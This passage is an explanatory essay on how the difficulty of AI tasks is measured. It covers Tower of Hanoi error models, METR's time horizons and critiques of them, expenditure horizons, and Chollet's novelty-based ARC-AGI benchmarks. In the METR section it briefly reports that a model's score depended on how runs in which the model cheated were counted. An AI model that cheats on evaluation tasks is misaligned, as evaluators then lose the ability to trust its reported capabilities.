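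Shojaee and colleagues' remaining evidence makes output limits an unlikely cause of the failures, but it does little to rule out small slips. In the 255-move Tower of Hanoi, the first mistake usually came after 40 or 50 moves, and in the 1,023-move version it came within about the first 100. A solver that slips about once in a hundred moves would produce similar results, because it would probably slip early in any long puzzle. They also removed the random choice between possible next tokens, and DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at eight disks. This rules out only one source of slips, since a model can compute the wrong token without any random choice.

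A constant error rate per move doesn't quite fit either, because success fell faster than it predicts. A rate that gives 50% success at 127 moves would give 84% at 31 moves and 25% at 255. Claude was nearly perfect at 31 moves and almost always failed at 255, where R1 succeeded 18% of the time.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation. They propose that small inaccuracies in how a model attends to earlier text build up over a long task, and that the model makes a mistake once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula depends on the length of the task, c, on a noise rate, r, and on the number of plausible ways to go wrong. If there are two such ways, it simplifies to

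accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. A constant error rate that also gave 63% at length 100 would give 80% at 50 and 40% at 200. Under the formula, accuracy stays high for a long stretch and then drops steeply, with no change in the model's grasp of the method. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing lists. It usually fitted well, but deviated systematically in some cases and failed completely in one. They present it as an alternative to the claim that reasoning collapses, and for the Tower of Hanoi it seems the more likely explanation.

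*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, took the original results as a sign that such models were very unlikely to reach AGI. It acknowledged that many people also make mistakes with eight disks, but argued that people invented computers to do such tedious work reliably. But by that standard, a fair test would let a language model write and run a program, which is close to what Lawsen did.

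### A million moves without an error

If models fail because of small slips, checking each move should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used gpt-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model without long reasoning, to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The model produced one move per call, given the current position, the previous move and the overall strategy. For each move, the system kept sampling answers, discarding any that were too long or in the wrong format, until one answer led every other by three votes.

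Voting works well when errors are rare and independent. If a model is right with probability p, and all its errors are the same wrong answer, the probability that this answer wins by k votes is about ((1 − p)/p)^k. At 99.9% accuracy and a lead of three votes, this is about one in a billion per move, or one in a thousand over the whole puzzle of about a million moves. Without voting, the chance of getting every move right would be less than 10^-455. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer puzzles would need only a few more votes per move.

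The result shows that enough repetition can make a weak model reliable over a very large number of steps if every step is easy. It doesn't show that the model can discover a strategy or divide an unfamiliar problem into steps, because Meyerson and colleagues supplied both. They say they were testing execution, not insight. A short program could also have printed the same moves with very little computation, so the result doesn't mean that gpt-4.1-mini had become a thousand times more capable than a model that stops at ten disks.

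Voting works less well when a model keeps making the same mistake. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tried similar voting on Checker Jumping and also gave the model the best strategy. OpenAI's o4-mini made few errors on any move of the Tower of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping it got most moves right almost every time, but with twelve or more checkers a side it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. On those moves, more votes make the wrong answer more certain to win. The hard moves were largely different for each model, so they depended on the solver as well as the puzzle. Counting steps misses this because it treats every move as equally hard.

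Pushkin and Abbé got further by having the model plan eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed, and by combining plans that started from neighbouring positions. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved Checker Jumping with 17 checkers a side, which takes 323 moves, in 80% of runs. Moves in Checker Jumping were harder for the models than moves in the Tower of Hanoi, so these 323 moves are arguably more impressive than the million in the Tower of Hanoi.

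### Newer models

Newer models can solve more complex versions of such puzzles, but without tools they still fail beyond some level of complexity. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) is the closest to a rerun of the Apple experiment and uses nine tasks of adjustable complexity. GPT-5 Pro, from 2025, gave valid solutions up to the fifth or sixth level on most of them, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview did almost as well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically failed between the first and third levels on tasks with many constraints or several planning steps. The models reached the highest levels on the Tower of Hanoi and failed earlier on SAT (the general form of 3-SAT), Checker Jumping and Rubik's Cube.

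*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) uses a task designed to rule out memorised solutions and shortcuts. A random hidden rule turns a string of zeros and ones into a single zero or one. The rule consists of many terms, and each active term that holds flips the answer. Given the terms found so far and a batch of new examples, the model must find the next term. It must work out the combined effect of the known terms on each example, undo that effect, and see which inputs explain what is left. Later terms require more undoing, but the procedure stays the same.

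Without tools, accuracy on the next term collapsed as the number of known terms grew, even for the 2026 models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. The collapse largely disappeared when the models, including small ones, could write and run code. Koplow and colleagues gave the models the correct earlier terms every time, so mistakes could not carry over from one term to the next. Mistakes within the calculation of a single term could still add up, but code removes most of those. The maximum problem size a model can handle therefore depends heavily on whether it has tools, and a score without them is a poor guide to what the model can do in ordinary use.

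### Bigger tasks and harder tasks

Several benchmarks use problems whose difficulty can be adjusted. NPHardEval (2023) groups its problems by complexity class and replaces them regularly. ZebraLogic (2025) uses logic-grid puzzles of increasing size. It also records how many contradictions a standard solver reaches in each puzzle, which is a better guide to the puzzle's difficulty than its size. BeyondBench (2025), which is also designed to resist contamination, includes the Tower of Hanoi. In one example with seven disks, a small Qwen model went wrong at move 23, continued with illegal moves, and declared the puzzle solved at move 63. The full solution has 127 moves, and 63 would have been right for six disks.

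*What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) draws on experience of reviewing tasks for Terminal Bench, which tests AI agents on work at a computer's command line. It advises against making a task harder by adding more of the same, and argues that "real difficulty is conceptual". A task should require the agent to find an approach and to work out what went wrong if that approach fails. Shortening a small program can be as hard as improving a large one if the target is strict enough. A language model can read and cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds, although the same work would take a person days.

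Bercovich is equally wary of tasks that agents fail because of a complicated output format or a tight limit on computing resources. The Tower of Hanoi with twelve disks is arguably such a task, since it requires thousands of moves without an error but no idea beyond those needed for three disks. Reliable repetition is still useful, and a benchmark may reasonably measure it, but solving the puzzle with more disks is weak evidence that a system can solve problems that need a new idea.

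Measuring difficulty by something other than size is hard because nobody knows how to count conceptual steps. Terminal Bench's current guidelines base difficulty on what would be hard for a human expert and rule out anything that an average undergraduate could finish within a few days. Bercovich also recommends running several leading models and reading their failed attempts to see whether they failed because the problem itself was hard. Both checks measure difficulty for particular solvers, so they lose the solver-independent scale that made adjustable puzzles attractive.

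## Difficulty as the time a person needs

A simpler way to measure a task's difficulty is to time a person doing it. The hours a skilled programmer spends on a job include false starts and the search for an approach as well as typing, so they may reflect some of the difficulty that a step count misses. Working time also puts a ten-second lookup and a two-week project on one scale, in a unit everyone understands.

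In 2023 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, defined levels of progress toward AGI by how long human experts are given to do a task. He called a system a "t-AGI" if it outperforms most human experts on most cognitive tasks when each expert has time t to do the task. A one-second AGI would have to recognise objects in pictures and answer trivia questions, and a one-hour AGI would have to sit exams and write articles. A one-month AGI would have to do things like write a large application or make a scientific discovery. Ngo thought that the systems of the time were already one-second AGIs and close to being one-minute AGIs, and that one-hour AGI was still a few years away.

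Testing this literally would require a sample of most cognitive tasks and a panel of experts for each, which nobody has assembled. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, also measures difficulty by the time people need, but mostly on software tasks. In March 2025, Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon, which is how long people need for the tasks that an AI system can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. It has since become the best-known measure of AI progress.

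### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these people as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. METR pays them to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of the n times.

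Suppose four engineers attempt a task. Three finish, in one, two and four hours, and the fourth gives up after eight. METR would leave out the fourth engineer's time and record the task as two hours long, which is the geometric mean of the three successful times (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4).

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, puts the typical number of attempts per task at about four. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead.

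Next, METR runs the AI system six times on every task, and a program marks each run as a success or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and relates the chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. It is 0 when p is 50% and about 1.39 when p is 80%. A higher α means a more capable system, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the value at which p is 80%.

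*tdko's Shortform* (2025) reported in August 2025 that METR had given OpenAI's GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Going from 25 to 137 minutes takes 2.45 doublings, so β is 1.39 / 2.45, or about 0.57. The curve through those two points predicts that GPT-5 succeeds on 94% of attempts at five-minute tasks, 66% at one-hour tasks and 26% at eight-hour tasks, so it should fail at some tasks shorter than its 50% horizon and succeed at some longer ones.

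Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no single benchmark had questions easy enough for GPT-2, a model from 2019, and hard enough for the models of 2025. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks. The shortest were 66 single steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, and the longest included research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. Measuring tasks by the time a person needs put them all on one scale, which percentages on separate benchmarks can't do.

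### What the number does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person needs for the tasks, not the time an AI system can work on its own. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Many short tasks don't add up to a long one either. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what they already tried. The million-move Tower of Hanoi probably wouldn't count as a long task, because one can calculate the position after any number of moves and give each stretch of moves to a different person.

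An eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a day's work in most jobs. METR's human times are closer to those of a new hire or freelancer than of someone who already knows the project. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam repeats an estimate that an insider may be up to ten times faster, and finds far shorter horizons in OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a program that marks the result, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

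Many readers still took the first results as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years. Second Thoughts replied that the study provides little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. This is because METR gave up breadth. Ngo's definition requires a system to handle most cognitive tasks, so one with a one-week horizon on software could be far from a one-week AGI.

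### The series and its breaks

The first chart, from March 2025, showed the leading model's 50% horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then retested 14 models.

| Model | 50% horizon, first suite | 50% horizon, January 2026 suite | Confidence interval, January 2026 |
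|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | 32–106 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | 74–201 min |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | 117–480 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | 170–729 min |

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, although the model was the same in both columns. Because the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, the trend became steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and calls this a natural consequence of updating the tasks without rigid selection criteria. The measured speed of AI progress therefore depends partly on which tasks METR happened to add.

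On 3 March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in regularization, a setting that limits how closely a fitted curve follows the data. According to METR's note on modelling assumptions from the same month, the fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

By then METR was running out of tasks hard enough for the newest models. Most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR can put an upper limit on a model's ability only if the model fails some tasks, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest ones. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." On 8 May METR added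 Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. For the next model it tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, the horizon depended on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated.

On 20 November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The models did worse on work that called for judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a work week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months.

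A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase in a year. It is nearly twice as fast as the original seven months but slower than the 89 days METR estimated in January for models since 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, written after the January update, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computation. It is unclear whether the change from 89 days to 3.6 months is the start of that slowdown, because the change of tasks in January had moved the doubling time by almost as much.

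The length of the horizon is more surprising than its rate of growth. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, reports that the trend from 2019 through 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, or about half of a 40-hour work week.

A difficulty rating of one work week is only as reliable as the human times it is based on, and long tasks are very expensive to time. Four attempts at a five-day task take twenty working days, and some of the four people may fail. In January, METR had human measurements for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. Human times are therefore least well measured at the top of the scale, where the newest models score.

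### Tasks that take people equally long

Tasks that take people equally long may not be equally hard for machines, even if the human times are measured perfectly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into METR's tasks but considers the exercise "based on a flawed premise", because it characterises difficulty by how long an expert takes. He describes a task of writing code to match payments across currencies and time zones. People took 23 hours and 37 minutes on average, and the specification alone runs to 3,000 words with many edge cases. Some of that time goes to reading the specification, which a language model does almost instantly, but the edge cases may be hard for both people and models.

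METR's own results show that the time a task takes people only partly predicts whether an AI system will succeed at it. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each task had been a coin flip for GPT-5, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. When a system attempted a task several times, all attempts had the same result in 83% of cases. That figure would have been about 60% if human time alone had determined the chance of success and the runs had been independent.

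GPT-5 can therefore do some tasks near its horizon and not others, and human time doesn't predict which. But over the whole range of METR's tasks, from seconds to about 30 hours, Nguyen and Fithian find that human time predicts machine difficulty well. Similarly, height is a good guide to weight in a group that runs from babies to adults, but a poor one among adults of nearly the same height. For software, time is a fairly good proxy for difficulty, though Marcus is right that the two aren't the same.

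### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for machines by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing log₂(t) with f(log₂(t)), where f is a smooth curve that may bend but never falls. The data then determine how much each extra minute adds to the difficulty.

They also built a fuller version with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates solvers' abilities and problems' difficulties together from a table of successes and failures. In this version, every task has its own difficulty, and the time a person needs explains only part of it. The rest comes from the family of similar tasks it belongs to and from the task itself.

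The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. For the AI systems tested, a half-hour task was about as hard as a two-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

To check that the bend wasn't an accident of fitting, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curves on four of them, and predicted the results on the fifth. Both of their versions did better than METR-style straight lines on all twelve measures of accuracy, though for most individual systems the improvement was within the margin of error. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly of GPT-4's generation. All the curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so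 the correction changes the chart's earlier estimates more than its recent ones.

Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each system an ability score that doesn't involve minutes. By an odd coincidence, these scores, once rescaled, matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability that gives the wrong number of minutes for part of its range. Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting the abilities directly where the conversion to time is doubtful, but the chart would then lose the unit of time that made it famous.

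They also warn that the conversion may bend again above 30 hours, where METR had no tasks at the time. The increase in difficulty from a one-week task to a two-week task may not equal the increase from a one-hour task to a two-hour task. Fitting another straight line wouldn't reveal the problem.

### A constant risk of failure

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler explanation for why machines fail more often at long tasks. Suppose that a system has a constant chance of going wrong in every minute of human working time, and that one fatal mistake ruins the task. This is the same assumption as a constant error rate per move in the Tower of Hanoi, with minutes instead of moves. Success then decays like a radioactive substance:

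p = 0.5^(t / T)

T is the half-life, which is also the 50% horizon. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, t = T × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or about 0.32 × T. A system with a 50% horizon of ten hours should have an 80% horizon of a little over three hours, regardless of the system or the tasks.

The measured 80% horizons are shorter than that. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. tdo gives the figures for two earlier models.

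| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon under Ord's model | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 93 min | 27 min |

These figures come from METR's first suite and predate the March correction. The figure for Opus 4.5 is especially uncertain, and the low end of METR's interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was 110 minutes. Even at that low end, 27 minutes is about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so the model overstates reliability on short tasks in all three cases.

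The idea behind the formula may still be right even though the formula fails. A system could face two kinds of task in equal numbers and follow Ord's model exactly on each, with a half-life of 30 minutes on one kind and 24 hours on the other. Its overall success rate would fall to 80% at about 21 minutes and to 50% at about two hours, a ratio of 0.17, which is very close to GPT-5's 0.18. The early drop would come from the tasks it is bad at, and the long tail from the tasks it is good at. GPT-5's tasks split into those it always solves and those it never solves, which suggests a mixture of this sort.

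Nguyen and Fithian found that two-minute and half-hour tasks were about equally difficult, which is harder to reconcile with Ord's half-life model. Under that model, an AI with a half-life of ten minutes should succeed on 87% of two-minute tasks but 13% of half-hour tasks. At least in that range, extra minutes of human work don't seem to bring extra chances to fail.

Elsewhere, the data are often not enough to tell the curves apart. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared a decay curve like Ord's with METR's logistic curve on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems. The two curves gave almost identical rankings of the models and horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper treats METR's curve as a convenient summary that doesn't explain how a model's reasoning degrades.

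The choice of curve matters more at high reliability. For GPT-5, Ord's model gives a 99% horizon of about two minutes, while the logistic curve through GPT-5's two measured points gives about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which is plausible but untested. Someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised would care much more about the 99% horizon than about the one on METR's chart.

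### Horizons outside software

METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. In July 2025, Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng of METR compared results from existing benchmarks. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, and at a hundredfold gap, a two-hour horizon in software corresponds to about a minute of computer use.

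In some fields human time hardly predicts machine success. Nguyen and Fithian point to METR's own results on questions about videos, where the correlation was low. This is to be expected, since a person has to watch a long video even if the question about it is easy. Nguyen and Fithian also cite Mertens and colleagues, who found in 2026 that human time was a poor predictor across a broad range of labour-market tasks. For robots, they suspect that something other than human time may be the best measure of difficulty.

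This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to use the chart to predict when AGI will arrive. Ngo's t-AGI uses a single t for most cognitive tasks. If a system's horizon is a week in software and a few minutes in another field, the software horizon is little guide to its t. In fields where the time a person needs doesn't predict whether the system succeeds, there is no meaningful horizon to include in an average.

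### Errors in the human times

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's chart tells us "almost nothing" about whether AI will soon replace much of the workforce. He objects to the artificial tasks, a limitation METR had already listed, and to the people who set the times, whom he calls an exceedingly small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR confirms that most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. It also thinks its times are probably longer than an expert would need, because its contractors start without the background that a professional has on the job.

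The contractors' times could all be wrong by the same large factor without affecting the trend. If every task takes half as long as METR recorded, every horizon is half as long too, but the horizons still double in the same number of months.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would lengthen or shorten horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises horizons by 28% to 47%, because the people who finish a hard task tend to be the quick ones. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Witkin's complaint about the sample therefore counts much more against a statement like "GPT-5 has a horizon of two hours"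 than against the claim that horizons double every few months.

An error that grows with the length of the task would change the trend, though. Suppose METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, so a task recorded as eight hours would take a typical engineer sixteen, while the times recorded for ten-minute tasks are correct. Going from ten minutes to eight hours takes 5.6 doublings, and going to sixteen hours takes 6.6, so the true doubling time would be about 15% shorter than the published one. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias without more data and asked METR to provide it. Estimated times for the longest tasks could introduce the same kind of error, in either direction.

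### Money instead of time

METR has also tried a measure that doesn't need a pass mark or a fixed length for each task. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget and the person above it. The costs include human labour, running the AI, and the computing that experiments need.

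METR estimated AI models' expenditure horizons on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Two of the most active contributors, and separately an AI model, estimated that people need about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six AI models then tried to improve on a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

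A budget measures difficulty better than time does when work can always be improved further, but using one still requires knowing what the work costs when people do it. METR considers its $2,500 estimate very uncertain. The contributors reported spending most of their time on ideas that didn't work, which the contest's list of records leaves out.

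## Difficulty as novelty

In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks. That spring the same model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that typically take a successful first-time player about eight minutes. Each game has a few simple rules, but players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. Measured by human working time, these games are far easier than a 12-hour programming job, so something else must have made them hard for the model. One candidate is novelty, meaning that the model had not learned what to do from its training.

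### Skill and how a system gets it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it with training data or by writing their own knowledge of the task into the program. Deep Blue's skill at chess came largely from people who understood chess and knew how to search through positions. Chollet therefore wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks, given its built-in knowledge and its experience.

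He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests on this principle and defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper in dialogue form, expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence is learning efficiency, but describes learning new skills efficiently as one sign of intelligence. That seems right, and a good measure of one important sign would still be useful.

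### Generalisation difficulty

Chollet's measure of novelty builds on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Let T be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples, and S the shortest program that does well enough on the test. Then

generalisation difficulty = K(S given T) / K(S)

The numerator is the number of bits needed to write S for someone who already has T. Generalisation difficulty is therefore the share of the solution's information that is missing from the best training solution.

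Suppose a system is trained on four numbers, with −3 and −1 labelled red and 2 and 4 labelled blue. In the toy language used earlier for letter series, where an instruction takes 4 bits and a number takes 5, the shortest rule that fits is "blue if above 0", which takes 9 bits. How much that rule helps depends on the test.

| Numbers in the test | Shortest rule that passes | Bits still missing | Generalisation difficulty |
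|---|---|---|---|
| Between −10 and 10, coloured as before | "blue if above 0" (9 bits) | 0 | 0 |
| Between −10 and 20, but red again above 10 | the same, plus "red if above 10" (18 bits) | 9 | 0.5 |
| Only above 10, and blue if divisible by 3 | "blue if divisible by 3" (9 bits) | 9 | 1 |

The rules in the top and bottom rows are equally long, so they are equally complex when measured by description length. The bottom rule is harder only because of what the system saw before the test.

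Two other quantities cover what a system brings to the task. Its priors are the share of the solution that it had before training began. Its experience is the share that it picked up from training data, counting only information that was both relevant and new to it at the time, so seeing the same example twice adds nothing. Leaving out some weights, Chollet's intelligence is an average over many tasks of

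skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Two hypothetical systems both get full marks on the middle test. System A had 3 of the 18 bits built in, learned 9 from the examples and came up with the other 6 itself. System B's programmers had built in the rule that the colours switch back above 10, so it started with 9 bits and learned the other 9. Priors and experience add up to two-thirds for A and to 1 for B, so A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.5. A test with a generalisation difficulty of zero adds nothing to a system's score, however well the system does on it.

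Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real AI system. Kolmogorov complexity isn't computable, and for a language model, T would have to be the shortest program that fits a large part of the internet. Chollet's formula describes what a test of novelty should reward, but the people who build such a test have to judge whether a problem is new.

### Coloured grids

Chollet's first attempt, published with the 2019 paper, was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. For example, the "before" grids might contain closed and broken green outlines, and the "after" grids might show the same outlines with the closed ones filled with yellow. The grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours.

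Every task is different, so memorised answers are useless, and a handful of examples is too few for ordinary statistical learning. To control for priors, Chollet designed the tasks to require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as object persistence and elementary geometry. He thought people and machines could then compete on fairly equal terms. But this limits only the knowledge a task requires, and a system can still have much more, including practice on thousands of similar grids.

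The first check that people could solve the test tasks was small, with at least one of three people solving each task. Chollet also admitted that he had no measure of the test's generalisation difficulty, and that the tasks might overlap enough to allow shortcuts.

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for a long time. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of a 2020 competition scored about 20% by trying a huge number of combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 an entry reached 53.5% by continuing to train on each task's examples during the test. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 then made rapid progress, while language models that answer without reasoning still did poorly in March 2026.

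ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the same format, but each task required more reasoning, such as applying several rules in sequence. More than 400 untrained people tried the tasks to make sure that every one was solvable. The best AI scores were about 3% in May 2025, and a table OpenAI published in September 2026 lists a score of 95%.

The foundation wants its tests to get harder for AI while staying easy for people. ARC-AGI-2 only partly meets that goal. People take about 300 seconds per task, compared with about 30 on ARC-AGI-1, so by working time the newer tasks are ten times harder. But they still take people only about five minutes, so novelty is a better explanation than length for why AI failed at them in 2025.

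### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid pairs with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the keys do, what counts as winning, and how to achieve it. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

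The designers considered it a mistake to make a game that merely scales up one mechanism, which would rule out the Tower of Hanoi with more disks. Their practical test for novelty was that two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions put end to end. This is the closest the series comes to measuring generalisation difficulty, since it measures how much of one solution is left to write once you have the other. But it compares the games with each other, whereas Chollet's definition compares the test tasks with what the system has already learned.

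To rule out lucky wins, the designers had a program press keys at random for up to a million steps. They rejected levels that random play could beat more than once in 10,000 tries, but were somewhat more lenient with the first level of each game, which serves as a tutorial.

The human study was far larger than the one in 2019. The foundation invited 486 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco, where they made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. They were paid $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and another $5 for every game they solved. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they played it.

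"Easy for humans" here means that some ordinary people succeed without preparation. The foundation means this when it reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, not that a typical person solves all of them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, which are the easier ones.

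### Scoring by the number of moves

A system can eventually win many games by trying everything, so ARC-AGI-3 also counts the moves it makes. For each level that the system completes,

level score = (moves by the human baseline / moves by the system)²

If the baseline is 10 moves, a system that takes 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. The baseline is roughly the median number of moves among people who finished the level, for example the third-best of five. Like METR's human times, it leaves out everyone who failed, which makes it stricter than a true average. A system that beats the baseline can earn a small bonus. The paper gives the maximum score as 115% per level, but its printed formula squares 1.15, which allows about 132%.

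Later levels count more, so the levels of a five-level game contribute 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths of the score. A system that matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many moves on the fourth and never finishes the fifth gets (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47%. The bonus can't raise a game's score above the weighted share of levels completed, which is 67% here. To save money, the foundation stops a system once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level, because finishing at that point would earn only 4% of the level's credit.

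Move counts are a sensible stand-in for experience in Chollet's sense, because each move gives the player a little new information about the game. But they don't include anything the system learned before the test. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that they don't include computation either, so a system may run enormous calculations between two moves without losing a point.

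The first scores were close to zero. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 0.25% for Opus 4.6 at the March launch, when the baseline was the second-best of ten players. The foundation's April revision uses the easier median baseline and puts Opus 4.6 ahead, with 0.50% to Gemini's 0.40%, but the order of the models means very little when scores are this low.

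### The dispute over harnesses

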